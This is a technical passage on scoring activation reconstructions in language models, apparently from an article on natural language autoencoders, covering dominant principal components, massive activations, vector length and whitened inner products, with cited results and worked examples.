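After centring, the outlier coordinate is 990 at the rare tokens and −10 at the ordinary ones. That −10 adds 100 to an ordinary token's squared length, as much as its content does. Two unrelated ordinary tokens, whose cosine was about 0 before centring, now have a cosine of about 0.5. Subtracting a mean that includes a few massive activations can therefore create the kind of offset that centring should remove. Computing the mean without those tokens avoids this. So does rescaling every activation to length 1 before computing the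 mean, which reduces the rare tokens' influence to almost nothing.

### How PC1 inflates the variance explained

Delisle and Tan measured how a dominant direction affects reconstruction scores. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the middle layers of ten language models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE rebuilt an activation from 64 directions in its dictionary. This method doesn't use written explanations, but its reconstructions are usually scored by the fraction of variance explained (FVE) or unexplained.

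The error along PC1 and the error outside it are at right angles, so their squares add. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, then

unexplained = w₁ × (unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (unexplained outside PC1)

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly. Error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is close to zero and

unexplained outside PC1 ≈ unexplained / (1 − w₁)

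The factor 1/(1 − w₁) is about 3 when PC1 holds 69% of the variance, and about 890 when it holds 99.9%. The measured ratios agreed with this formula to within 0.2%. Four of the models show how much difference it makes:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Variance explained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
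| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. Among the nine models in the full comparison, they scored best on total variance and worst outside PC1. Anyone using total variance, the usual score, to choose between models or layers would have been misled in this case.

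Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". Measurements of what PC1 encodes support that name for these models. The algebra alone does not, because it would be the same if PC1 held the most interesting information in the activation.

### Finding the tokens responsible

The simplest fix is to leave out the first token, since it is so often a sink, but this works only in some models. When Delisle and Tan fitted PC1 again on the remaining tokens, its share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. It was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B.

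Even the result for Llama depends on whether the input includes the special marker that the tokenizer normally adds at the start of each text. The massive activations occur mainly at that marker. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the marker and left out the first token, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position lowered PC1's share only from 77% to 67%, but dropping all special tokens lowered it to 15%.

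Filtering out massive activations by vector length works better than filtering by position, because a massive activation makes the whole vector very long wherever it occurs. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan left out every activation more than five times as long as the median. This removed only 0.8% of the activations, but PC1's share dropped from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

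Including those few long activations can raise or lower a score. One of the SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested had an FVE of 0.78 at layer 18 with all tokens and 0.67 without the long ones. The corresponding SAE for layer 7 had an FVE of −0.02 with all tokens and 0.76 without the long ones. Its developers had removed very long activations from its training data, and it evidently handled them badly. A score that excludes such tokens doesn't measure how faithful their explanations are, so evaluators should report the cutoff and the number of excluded tokens with the result.

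### What changes when vectors have length 1

These SAEs were scored mostly on activations at their original lengths. NLA training usually rescales activations to equal length first, so a token whose activation is a hundred times longer than the rest counts no more than any other token.

This probably shrinks the effect a great deal. OpenAI's published SAEs for GPT-2 centre and rescale each activation, and Delisle and Tan scored one of them with and without rescaling. The unexplained fraction outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total unexplained fraction at the original lengths, but only 1.03 times after rescaling, as expected if PC1 held about 3% of the variance. They also found that in Pythia-1.4B, an activation's coefficient on PC1 has a correlation above 0.999 with its length, so that coefficient is very nearly a measure of length, which rescaling makes equal for all tokens.

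Rescaling a vector multiplies all its coordinates by the same number, so each coordinate's share of the squared length stays the same. Rescaling therefore cannot help with an outlier coordinate that is large at every token, such as the one in XLNet.

Rare tokens can also still matter if the ordinary activations are very alike. Suppose 1% of activations are massive and point at right angles to the mean direction of the others. If the mean cosine between ordinary activations is 0, the gap between the two groups accounts for about 1% of the variance after rescaling. If it is 0.9, the gap accounts for about 16%, because so little other variance remains. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports activations whose variance lay in very few directions even after layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. Centring them still left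 many of an SAE's features dead, meaning they never became active.

The literature seems to contain no direct measurements on the rescaled activations that NLAs reconstruct. Such measurements would be useful because the models researchers often choose for this work are strongly affected before rescaling. PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance at layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B, and the released NLA for the instruction-tuned version of that model describes layer 20. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, train on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. In the base version of that model, PC1's share is 99% at layer 18 and 75% at layer 30.

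The model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports an FVE of 0.752, but the FVE outside PC1 depends on the missing number, PC1's share of the variance after rescaling. If the NLA reconstructs PC1 perfectly and PC1 holds 3% of the variance, the FVE outside it is 0.74, close to the published figure. If PC1 holds 50%, the FVE outside it is 0.50, and at 70% it is only 0.17. The result for GPT-2 makes a low share more likely, but GPT-2 is a much smaller and older model.

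### Running the check

Contributions by coordinate take the least computation. We average each coordinate's contribution over matched pairs (an activation and its own reconstruction) and again over shuffled pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, an even split would give each coordinate about 0.03% of the cosine. A coordinate that supplies a third of both the matched and the shuffled cosine contains an offset common to all the vectors. The difference between a coordinate's two averages is more informative, because these differences add up to the matched cosine minus the shuffled cosine. If five coordinates supply most of that total, the explanations distinguish activations mainly through those five.

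This would miss a dominant direction spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates, so PC1 needs a separate check on the same vectors the score uses. For an NLA, that means rescaling each activation to length 1 and subtracting the mean before finding PC1 and its share of the variance. PC1 and the mean should come from texts outside the evaluation set. Repeating the calculation without activations that were more than five times the median length before rescaling shows whether a few tokens account for PC1's share.

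The score with PC1 removed comes next. If v₁ is the unit vector along PC1 and h is a centred activation,

h⊥ = h − (v₁ · h) v₁

is what remains of the activation. Applying the same formula to the centred reconstruction gives a pair of vectors from which to recompute the FVE, the centred cosine and the shuffled baseline. Dividing the unexplained fraction by 1 − w₁ is no substitute for this, because the shortcut assumes a nearly perfect reconstruction of PC1. That was true of the SAEs, but an NLA has to convey PC1 in words. If it reconstructs PC1 no better than everything else, removing PC1 leaves the FVE where it was.

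If removing PC1 closes the gap between matched and shuffled pairs, that would mean the explanations conveyed the position along PC1 and little else. A large drop in the plain cosine alone doesn't show this, because the shuffled baseline may drop just as far. Removing a random direction instead of PC1 is a useful control. In a space of several thousand dimensions, this should barely change the score, and a noticeable change probably means there is a mistake in the code.

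Standardising the coordinates before taking the cosine is an alternative to removing PC1. It handles outliers on single coordinates, but it leaves the coordinates correlated, so a direction spread across many of them can still dominate. It also gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, which can amplify noise.

### When ranks do better than cosine

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within its vector, from smallest to largest, and then correlates the two lists of ranks. If a vector's largest coordinate is 1,000, it has the same effect on the score as if it were only slightly larger than the second largest.

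Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when this is an improvement by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. Parupudi scored each measure by its agreement with human labels on seven datasets of sentence pairs, and classed a model as crowded if its most variable coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance.

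For the ten models below that line, no measure was usefully better than cosine; the best alternative improved the agreement by only 0.001 on average. For the nine crowded models, cosine's agreement averaged 0.324. The best alternative improved it by 0.055, and rank correlation alone improved it by 0.053. Measures that add up absolute differences between coordinates also did well, since they don't square the large differences.

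The size of the gain correlated strongly with the share of variance in one coordinate, with a linear correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in a single coordinate. The mean cosine between random pairs was a weaker predictor, at 0.69, though the gap between the two predictors was smaller on a rank scale. A moderate mean cosine therefore does not rule out a dominant coordinate.

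Parupudi then removed the top ten principal components from the crowded models. Cosine's agreement with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the models that were not crowded, removing the top components made cosine slightly worse, by 0.014, because those components held useful information. Routinely removing PC1 without first checking that it dominates can therefore make cosine worse.

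Rescaling every vector to length 1 changed the average gain by less than 0.001, so NLAs may not be safe just because their training fixes the length. But these were sentence vectors, which many of the base models produced by averaging over tokens. A massive activation at one token can dominate such an average and make every sentence vector point in a similar direction, and rescaling the average doesn't change its direction. GPT-2's averaged vectors had a mean cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. If Holmström and colleagues also averaged over tokens, the same effect might explain why their mean cosine for Qwen3-8B was so much higher than the score of Chalnev's reconstructor, which worked with individual tokens. Bazzani and Mossing train an NLA on averages over as many as 256 tokens, but they avoid this problem by dividing each activation by its length before averaging.

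A rank correlation is better used alongside the cosine than in place of it. Parupudi could check each measure against human judgements of similarity, but no such labels exist for pairs of activations and reconstructions. Ranks also give thousands of small coordinates, many of them perhaps noise, as much influence as the large ones. Training an NLA to minimise squared error doesn't specifically reward getting the order of those small values right, so a low rank correlation doesn't show that its explanations are poor. A rank correlation also needs a shuffled baseline. If the coordinates have different means, the same ones tend to rank high in every vector, so unrelated activations will have a positive rank correlation unless they are centred first.

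### A dominant direction can matter to the model

A direction that distorts the score can still be useful to the model. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's coefficient on PC1 with the average coefficient and measured the model's next-token prediction loss. The loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while doing the same to random directions left it at about 2.59. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61.

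Timkey and van Schijndel had found almost the opposite in GPT-2 and XLNet, where setting the rogue dimensions to zero hardly changed the predictions. The choice of layers may explain the difference. Timkey and van Schijndel intervened in the last four layers, and their starkest results come from the final one, where no later attention layer could use a sink. Delisle and Tan intervened in the middle of the network, with half the layers still to follow.

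The PC1 coefficient needed to keep the loss low may depend very little on the text. When Delisle and Tan set the coefficient to its average at each token position instead of its overall average, the loss returned almost to its original value in Llama (2.60) and GPT-2 (3.93). In Qwen the loss was still too high, at 4.44, presumably because its massive activations also occur at positions that differ from text to text.

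They also tested how much information a linear regression could extract from PC1. Across eight models, PC1 accounted for at most 1.4% of the variance in how common the current token is, while the rest of the activation accounted for more than 91%. PC1 accounted for at most 6% of the variance in the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the rest of the activation for at least 60%. Llama was an exception on one measure. PC1 accounted for 32% of the variance in how surprising the next token turned out to be, and the rest of the activation for only 19%.

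An explanation that leaves out PC1 therefore usually omits little that a reader would want to know about the text. But replacing the activation with a reconstruction that lacks PC1 could still make the model's predictions much worse. When Delisle and Tan train an SAE on activations without PC1, they add the original PC1 component back before passing the result to the model.

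## Deciding what to do about vector length

Cosine similarity ignores an activation's length. The verbalizer doesn't receive that length either, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to the same length. An explanation can therefore convey the original length only if it can be inferred from the activation's direction. The reconstructor in the released NLAs outputs a vector of length 1, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*.

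Rescaling a Qwen2.5-7B activation vector to a fixed length discards its original length, one of the 3,584 numbers needed to specify the vector. Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the model uses the length.

### What the next layer receives

The best reason to discard length is that the model does much the same. In most language models, a normalisation step rescales the activation before each attention or feed-forward block. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Apart from learned constants that are the same for every activation, it computes

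RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates. Multiplying h by ten changes nothing, so the block's output depends only on the direction of h. A last normalisation step comes before the model's prediction, which therefore depends only on the direction of the final activation.

Tests of what researchers can extract from activations support this. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares probes that recover a sentence's grammatical tree from raw and from layer-normalised activations. The best probes recovered 77.6% of the tree's links from raw activations and 77.4% from normalised ones. The difference exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where raw lengths grow sharply. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) trained probes to identify parts of speech.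 Accuracy was 82.3% with the full activation, 81.6% with the direction alone and 29.7% with the length alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Lengths may also vary too little to carry much information. If an activation had 3,584 independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal variance, its length would typically vary by only about 1.2%. Real coordinates are not independent, but *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) still found that lengths fell within a narrow range. Guda compared one activation per prompt, which probably left out the massive activations at first tokens.

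In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's division by each token's own standard deviation with division by a fixed number, and fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with the change. The largest model's loss on held-out web text was 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place. The fine-tuning also pushed activations at different positions towards the same standard deviation, so the result shows that GPT-2 can learn to work with more uniform lengths, but not that the original model made no use of differences in length.

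### How long vectors dominate a squared error

Squared error splits exactly into a part for length and a part for direction:

‖h − ĥ‖² = (‖h‖ − ‖ĥ‖)² + 2‖h‖‖ĥ‖(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

If the reconstruction ĥ has the same length as h, the squared error is 2‖h‖²(1 − cos). Raw squared error therefore weights each token by the squared length of its activation, whereas an average of cosines weights every token equally.

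Suppose 99 tokens have activations of length 10, each reconstructed with a cosine of 0.9, and one token has an activation of length 100, reconstructed with a cosine of 0.5. The mean cosine is 0.896, so the long activation barely affects it. But if all the reconstructions have the right length, that one activation accounts for 83% of the raw squared error.

Equal weighting is the natural choice for someone who reads explanations one token at a time. The longest activations often carry the least information about the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point out that the first token can attend only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, its activation is always the same. They also tried to predict which of four topics a passage was about from activations at the positions that drew the most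 attention, and did no better than chance. Equal weighting still counts such tokens, though. In a set of ten-token prompts, a start marker that is trivial to reconstruct would make up a tenth of the average.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered the weighting problem with Gemma-3-27B, which has rare activations much longer than the rest. These produced a heavy tail of very large errors, so the team added the logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. On a logarithmic scale, an error 10,000 times larger than another is only 9.2 units higher. The team later began rescaling all activations before computing errors. This removed the tail, because the squared distance between two unit vectors cannot exceed 4, and left no very large errors for the logarithm to compress.

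In informal experiments without the logarithm, training converged more slowly and results on the chain-of-thought evaluations were slightly worse, but the explanations scored substantially higher for writing quality and coherence at the same FVE. The team now suggests that removing the logarithm may be better.

Raw errors are also hard to compare between layers and models, because activation lengths differ so much. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that mean length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama over the five layers it examined. At the same layer, activations in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as those in Llama. If the cosine is the same and the predicted lengths are correct, activations that are 20 times as long give a squared error 400 times as large. The FVE divides by the variance, which corrects for the overall scale,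 but long activations within a set still get extra weight.

That weight can change a study's conclusion. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), Gemma-3-12B was the only model in the panel above a reference value for effective depth. Its first-position activation was 11 times the usual length at layer 7. Giving every token the same length before averaging brought Gemma below the reference value too.

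### How length limits what later layers can change

The argument for keeping length is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

A short activation (3, 0) and a long one (30, 0) point the same way, so normalisation makes them identical and the next layer adds the same vector to both, say (0, 3).

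| | Before | After | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short activation | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | 45° |
| Long activation | (30, 0) | (30, 3) | 5.7° |

Normalisation removes an activation's length before the next layer's computation, but the layer then adds its output to the unnormalised activation. Here, that addition lowers the cosine between the two activations from 1 to 0.77. A reconstruction with a perfect cosine and the wrong length can therefore lead to a different prediction several layers later.

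Activations generally get longer with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes this to the growing number of vectors in the sum, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that the growth is exponential in several models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and stays much lower until the last few layers.

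Vardhan and Teja compared the effects of errors in length and direction. In Pythia-410M, they moved activations a fixed distance at every token position in layers 8 to 15, either by stretching or shrinking them or by rotating them in a random direction. Activations in these layers typically had lengths of 15 to 25. Before any change, the model had a loss of 4.107 and preferred the grammatical sentence in 89.5% of pairs that differed in subject–verb agreement.

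| Measurement | Length changed | Direction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss, distance 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| Increase in loss, distance 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| Agreement accuracy, distance 5 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| Agreement accuracy, distance 10 | 56.0% | 77.1% |

Errors in direction harmed next-word prediction far more than errors in length did, which supports scoring direction, but errors in length did more harm to grammatical agreement. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical tree. They found a correlation of only 0.14, so depth would account for about 2% of the variance in length and can hardly be the whole explanation.

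The loss result reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where small changes in length did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect RMSNorm is responsible. If so, the result matters for NLAs, whose open target models also use RMSNorm. Scale could also explain the reversal. The test used absolute distances, and if TinyLlama's activations are as short as those of the Llama model in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a distance of 1 or 2 could be a large part of an activation's length. Repeating the test with distances set as a percentage of activation length would help separate the two explanations.

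### What an activation's length encodes

A vector's length correlates with how common its token is, at least at the model's input. Bernas and colleagues cite earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter input vectors than rare ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its input vector's coordinates. Information about token counts remains recoverable after LayerNorm makes the lengths equal, so the direction must also carry some of it.

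*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) tests an earlier proposal that activations vary less at later positions, which would let a model use their size to tell positions apart. In small trained models, size did indicate token order, but after the first layer it was generally a worse indicator than the cosines between activations.

The evidence on confidence is more mixed. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared activation length with the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the last quarter of the layers, the rank correlation was 0.52 to 0.67 across three Qwen3 models and a Llama 3 model, so longer activations tended to go with less certain predictions. Activations were also longer when the models reasoned in writing before answering.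 *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) cautions that typical lengths depend on a model's architecture and that a large length does not always mean high entropy. Both can be right, because length may track uncertainty within one model without giving a scale that works across models.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mechanism that could produce such a correlation. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores for possible next tokens. They make the activation longer, so the final LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. This brings the scores closer together, which makes the model less confident but usually leaves its top prediction the same.

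An entropy neuron's effect on confidence is still detectable after activations are rescaled to length 1. Suppose the first coordinate determines the token scores and the second has no effect on them. If the neuron changes (10, 0) to (10, 10), the unit vector changes from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The lower confidence is now a change in direction, which a cosine can detect. A correlation between length and some property therefore doesn't show that a cosine misses that property. A better test is whether length still helps to predict the property once the direction is known.

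### Choosing a length for the verbalizer

Anyone using the verbalizer has to choose a length for the vector that replaces its placeholder token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a constant length much larger than that of a typical input vector. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers with little change, as the long activation did in the example above, until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

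To choose the constant, they fine-tuned verbalizers at several scales, once with the correct summaries and once with randomly assigned ones. The best scale was the one with the largest gap in final loss between the two, since a large gap means the verbalizer is using the activation. Across several open models, the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer was a good approximation of the best scale. Unlike a mean, a percentile hardly changes when a few activations are extremely long.

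The verbalizer is sensitive to this constant, and the team did not retune it during reinforcement learning. Anyone who runs a released NLA should use the scale it was trained with, because the wrong input scale could cause a low cosine. In informal experiments, replacing the constant with a learned affine map worked slightly better.

### When to report an error in length

A reconstruction also needs a length before it can go back into the target model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace an activation with a reconstruction, they give the reconstruction the original's length:

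‖h‖ × ĥ / ‖ĥ‖

In the steering experiments, the added vector's length is set as a multiple of ‖h‖, the length of the original activation. This is sensible, but it means that a successful result doesn't show that the explanation conveyed the length.

If the reconstructor predicts a length, the error is easiest to read as a ratio, ‖ĥ‖/‖h‖. The absolute value of the ratio's logarithm is the same whether the reconstruction is twice as long as the original or half as long. The median of this value is a good summary, and a high percentile shows whether a few tokens have very large errors. Always predicting the layer's median length gives a baseline. If an NLA outputs unit vectors, there is no length error to report, only the rule used to restore the length.

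The choice of length matters most when the original activation is unavailable, for instance when someone writes a new explanation and wants to turn it into an activation. To check in advance whether length affects the output, one can keep each activation's true direction, replace its length with the layer's median, and measure how much the model's output changes. The test uses no explanation or reconstructor, so any change comes from the length alone. If the output barely changes, the cosine is enough for that use.

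Reporting the error in length adds little when the aim is to learn what a text conveys about an activation's direction, or to compare several explanations of the same activation. It is also unnecessary for activations taken just before the final normalisation step, because the model's prediction depends only on their direction.

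## Reweighting directions: whitening and other inner products

Removing PC1 from a score gives one direction a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Whitening adjusts the weight of every direction, so a direction that hardly varies counts as much as PC1. The resulting score is better only if the low-variance directions hold something worth explaining, and the evidence on that is mixed.

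### The error as a weighted sum

Let δ = h − ĥ be the reconstruction error, the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. A general form of the squared error is

δᵀMδ

where M is a matrix that sets how much each direction counts. If M is diagonal, with weights m₁, m₂ and so on, this is m₁δ₁² + m₂δ₂² + …. Off-diagonal entries let M weight directions that mix several coordinates. When M is the identity matrix, every weight is 1 and the result is the plain squared error. NLA researchers still use that choice, as Bazzani and Mossing did in November 2026. Standardising the coordinates amounts to a diagonal M containing one over each coordinate's variance. Whitening takes M = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair.

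M also defines an inner product, a generalised dot product, and with it a cosine:

cos_M(a, b) = aᵀMb / √(aᵀMa × bᵀMb)

The effect is easiest to see along the principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i, and uᵢ the fraction of that variance that the reconstructions leave unexplained. With d components,

plain unexplained fraction = Σ λᵢuᵢ / Σ λᵢ

whitened unexplained fraction = Σ uᵢ / d

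The plain score averages the uᵢ weighted by variance, while the whitened score weights them equally. When Delisle and Tan scored their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 had 99.9% of the weight. In a whitened score it would have 1/3,584, or 0.03%.

Whitened scores are low because whitening counts all directions equally. Suppose an explanation lets the reconstructor recover 100 of 3,584 components perfectly and predict the mean for the rest. If those 100 account for 81% of the variance, the centred cosine is about 0.9, but the whitened cosine is √(100/3,584), or 0.17. Shuffled pairs would score around 0 ± 0.02, so 0.17 is clearly better than chance. A whitened cosine therefore needs its own shuffled baseline and isn't comparable with an ordinary cosine.

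### How to compute a whitened cosine

1. Collect activations from texts outside the evaluation set, at the same layer and the same kinds of position. Rescale them to length 1 if the score does so. Compute their mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. Shrink the covariance, for example by adding a small constant ε to each diagonal entry: Σ_ε = Σ + εI.
3. Find a matrix W for which WᵀW = Σ_ε⁻¹.
4. Compute W(h − μ) and W(ĥ − μ), using the same μ and W for both.
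5. Take the cosine of the two results, then repeat with shuffled pairs.

Fitting a separate mean and covariance to the reconstructions would hide some of their errors, such as a biased mean.

Many matrices W satisfy step 3. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) uses PCA whitening. If the covariance is EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal components and the diagonal matrix D holds their variances, then W = D^(−1/2)Eᵀ expresses each activation in principal-component coordinates and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In practice, the paper adds a small constant to each variance first. ZCA whitening adds a rotation back to the original axes, W = ED^(−1/2)Eᵀ, so that each whitened coordinate stays close to the original one. Rotations don't change cosines, so PCA and ZCA whitening give the same score. The choice matters only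 for measures that treat coordinates separately, such as a rank correlation.

Computing W is also unnecessary. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) puts Σ_ε⁻¹ directly into the formula for cos_M and solves a system of linear equations.

Whitening removes anisotropy. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied ZCA whitening to 2,000 randomly sampled vectors from each of seven embedding models, and the cosines between these vectors fell substantially in every model, however high they had been. But whitening would do the same to noise, so the fall doesn't show whether the remaining differences are meaningful.

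### Why small variances are a problem

Whitening divides by estimated variances, so the directions with the smallest estimates get the largest weights. Suppose the true variance were 1 in each of 3,584 directions, so that whitening should change nothing. Random matrix theory predicts that with 7,168 independent activations, two per dimension, the estimated variances would range from about 0.09 to 2.9, and some directions would get nearly 12 times their proper weight. With 358,400 activations, the range narrows to 0.81 to 1.21. Activations from the same document are not independent, so taking several from each document raises the number needed.

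With fewer activations than dimensions, some estimated variances are exactly zero and Σ has no inverse. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment* estimated each layer's covariance from 600 hidden states and set ε to 0.001. If the hidden states have thousands of dimensions, 600 of them leave most directions with an estimated variance of zero. The compared vectors' components in those directions get a weight of 1/0.001, or 1,000, which comes entirely from ε.

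Adding ε changes the weight of a direction from 1/λ to 1/(λ + ε), so no weight can exceed 1/ε. As ε grows, the weights become more equal, and the score moves from the whitened cosine towards the plain centred cosine. The choice of ε can therefore change which of two methods scores higher.

For example, suppose there are four uncorrelated directions, two with a variance of 1 and two with a variance of 0.01. The centred activation is (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1), which is one standard deviation along each direction. Reconstruction A is (1, 1, 0.1, −0.1), which is right except for the sign of one low-variance coordinate. Reconstruction B is (1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which is right except that one high-variance coordinate is a fifth of its correct value.

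| ε | Cosine for A | Cosine for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full whitening) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Very large (no whitening) | 0.99 | 0.83 |

B ranks above A when ε is 0.01 but below it when ε is 0.1. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two reconstructions have different strengths.

A value of ε copied from another paper may have a very different effect. For activations of length 1, the variances add up to 1 minus the anisotropy A. If A is 0.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, the average variance per direction is 0.4/3,584, or about 0.0001. An ε of 0.001 is about nine times that average and would leave most directions with almost equal weights. On raw activations with an average variance of 10, the same ε would barely limit the whitening. It is safer to set ε as a fraction of the average variance, fix it before comparing methods, and report the score at two or three values.

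Better still, one can report the unexplained fraction separately for bands of principal components, such as 1–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and the rest. The score for any ε is a weighted average over those components, so the bands show why a ranking changes with ε. They also show whether the explanations convey anything about the low-variance directions.

### Evidence that low-variance directions hold concepts

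Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, cite two papers from 2021 in which whitening improved sentence embeddings (single vectors that represent whole sentences) by counteracting anisotropy. They suggest that whitening may help because language models tend to represent concepts in low-variance directions.

To test this, they took 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male–female or country–capital. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the paired words' final-layer activations. They then measured how much of this concept vector lay along directions in which the model's unembeddings have high or low variance. Unembeddings are the vectors that a model multiplies with its final activation to score each possible next token.

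Suppose we add up a vector's squared length one direction at a time, starting with the direction of highest variance. On average over 17 models, a random vector reached half of its squared length after directions holding 76% of the total variance, and a concept vector after 93%. Concept vectors clearly leaned more towards low-variance directions than random vectors did in 14 of the models. In two small Llama models they were about the same as random vectors, and in OLMoE they leaned towards high-variance directions.

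Subtracting one word's activation from another's cancels whatever the two share, which could remove high-variance components and create this pattern artificially. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a few models using sparse autoencoder features and linear probes, which don't involve subtraction, and the pattern remained.

When they added the high-variance part of a concept vector to Gemma-2-2B's activations, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part at the same strength. In six of eight models, the top tenth of directions by variance were better for identifying parts of speech than the bottom tenth. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. A released NLA describes activations from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, there was also no sign that high-variance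 additions did more damage than low-variance ones.

This finding may not apply to a whitened score for activations, which uses the variance across activations. A direction can vary little across the unembeddings and a lot across activations. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance of activations may show a different structure. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by repeating their measurement with the covariance that a whitened score uses.

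Sarawatula and Klindt trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without PCA whitening, and measured how well a single learned feature could answer yes-or-no questions about a text. For one type of autoencoder, whitening raised accuracy from 75.7% to 81.2% but lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 81.3% to 77.2%. The other type had almost the same gain and loss. Features can evidently become more useful while reconstruction gets worse, which counts against treating FVE as the only measure of quality.

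It is weaker evidence for whitening the score. Their autoencoders found features in the whitened space but converted each reconstruction back before computing the error, so the training error was still δᵀδ. Whitening changed how the autoencoders represented activations.

Results from NLA training weakly support reweighting. As Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs, the explanations first got better and then worse at revealing when a book was written and what method the model might have used on a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. They suggest that such information may add too little to the reconstruction to survive further training. Low variance would be one reason for that, although they did not measure the variance.

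### The causal inner product

A different choice of M comes from the way a model turns activations into predictions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other, as with the language of a word and the gender it refers to. Under their causal inner product, the vectors for two such concepts are at right angles. Park and colleagues estimate it for unembeddings γ and γ′ as

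γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

which is whitening applied to the unembeddings.

Using the same matrix for activations would be an error, because activations are on the other side of the dot product. If we multiply every unembedding by a matrix A, we have to multiply every final activation by the inverse transpose of A to keep the token scores the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this pair of transformations. When A whitens the unembeddings, the inner product between two activations works out as

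hᵀ Cov(γ) h′

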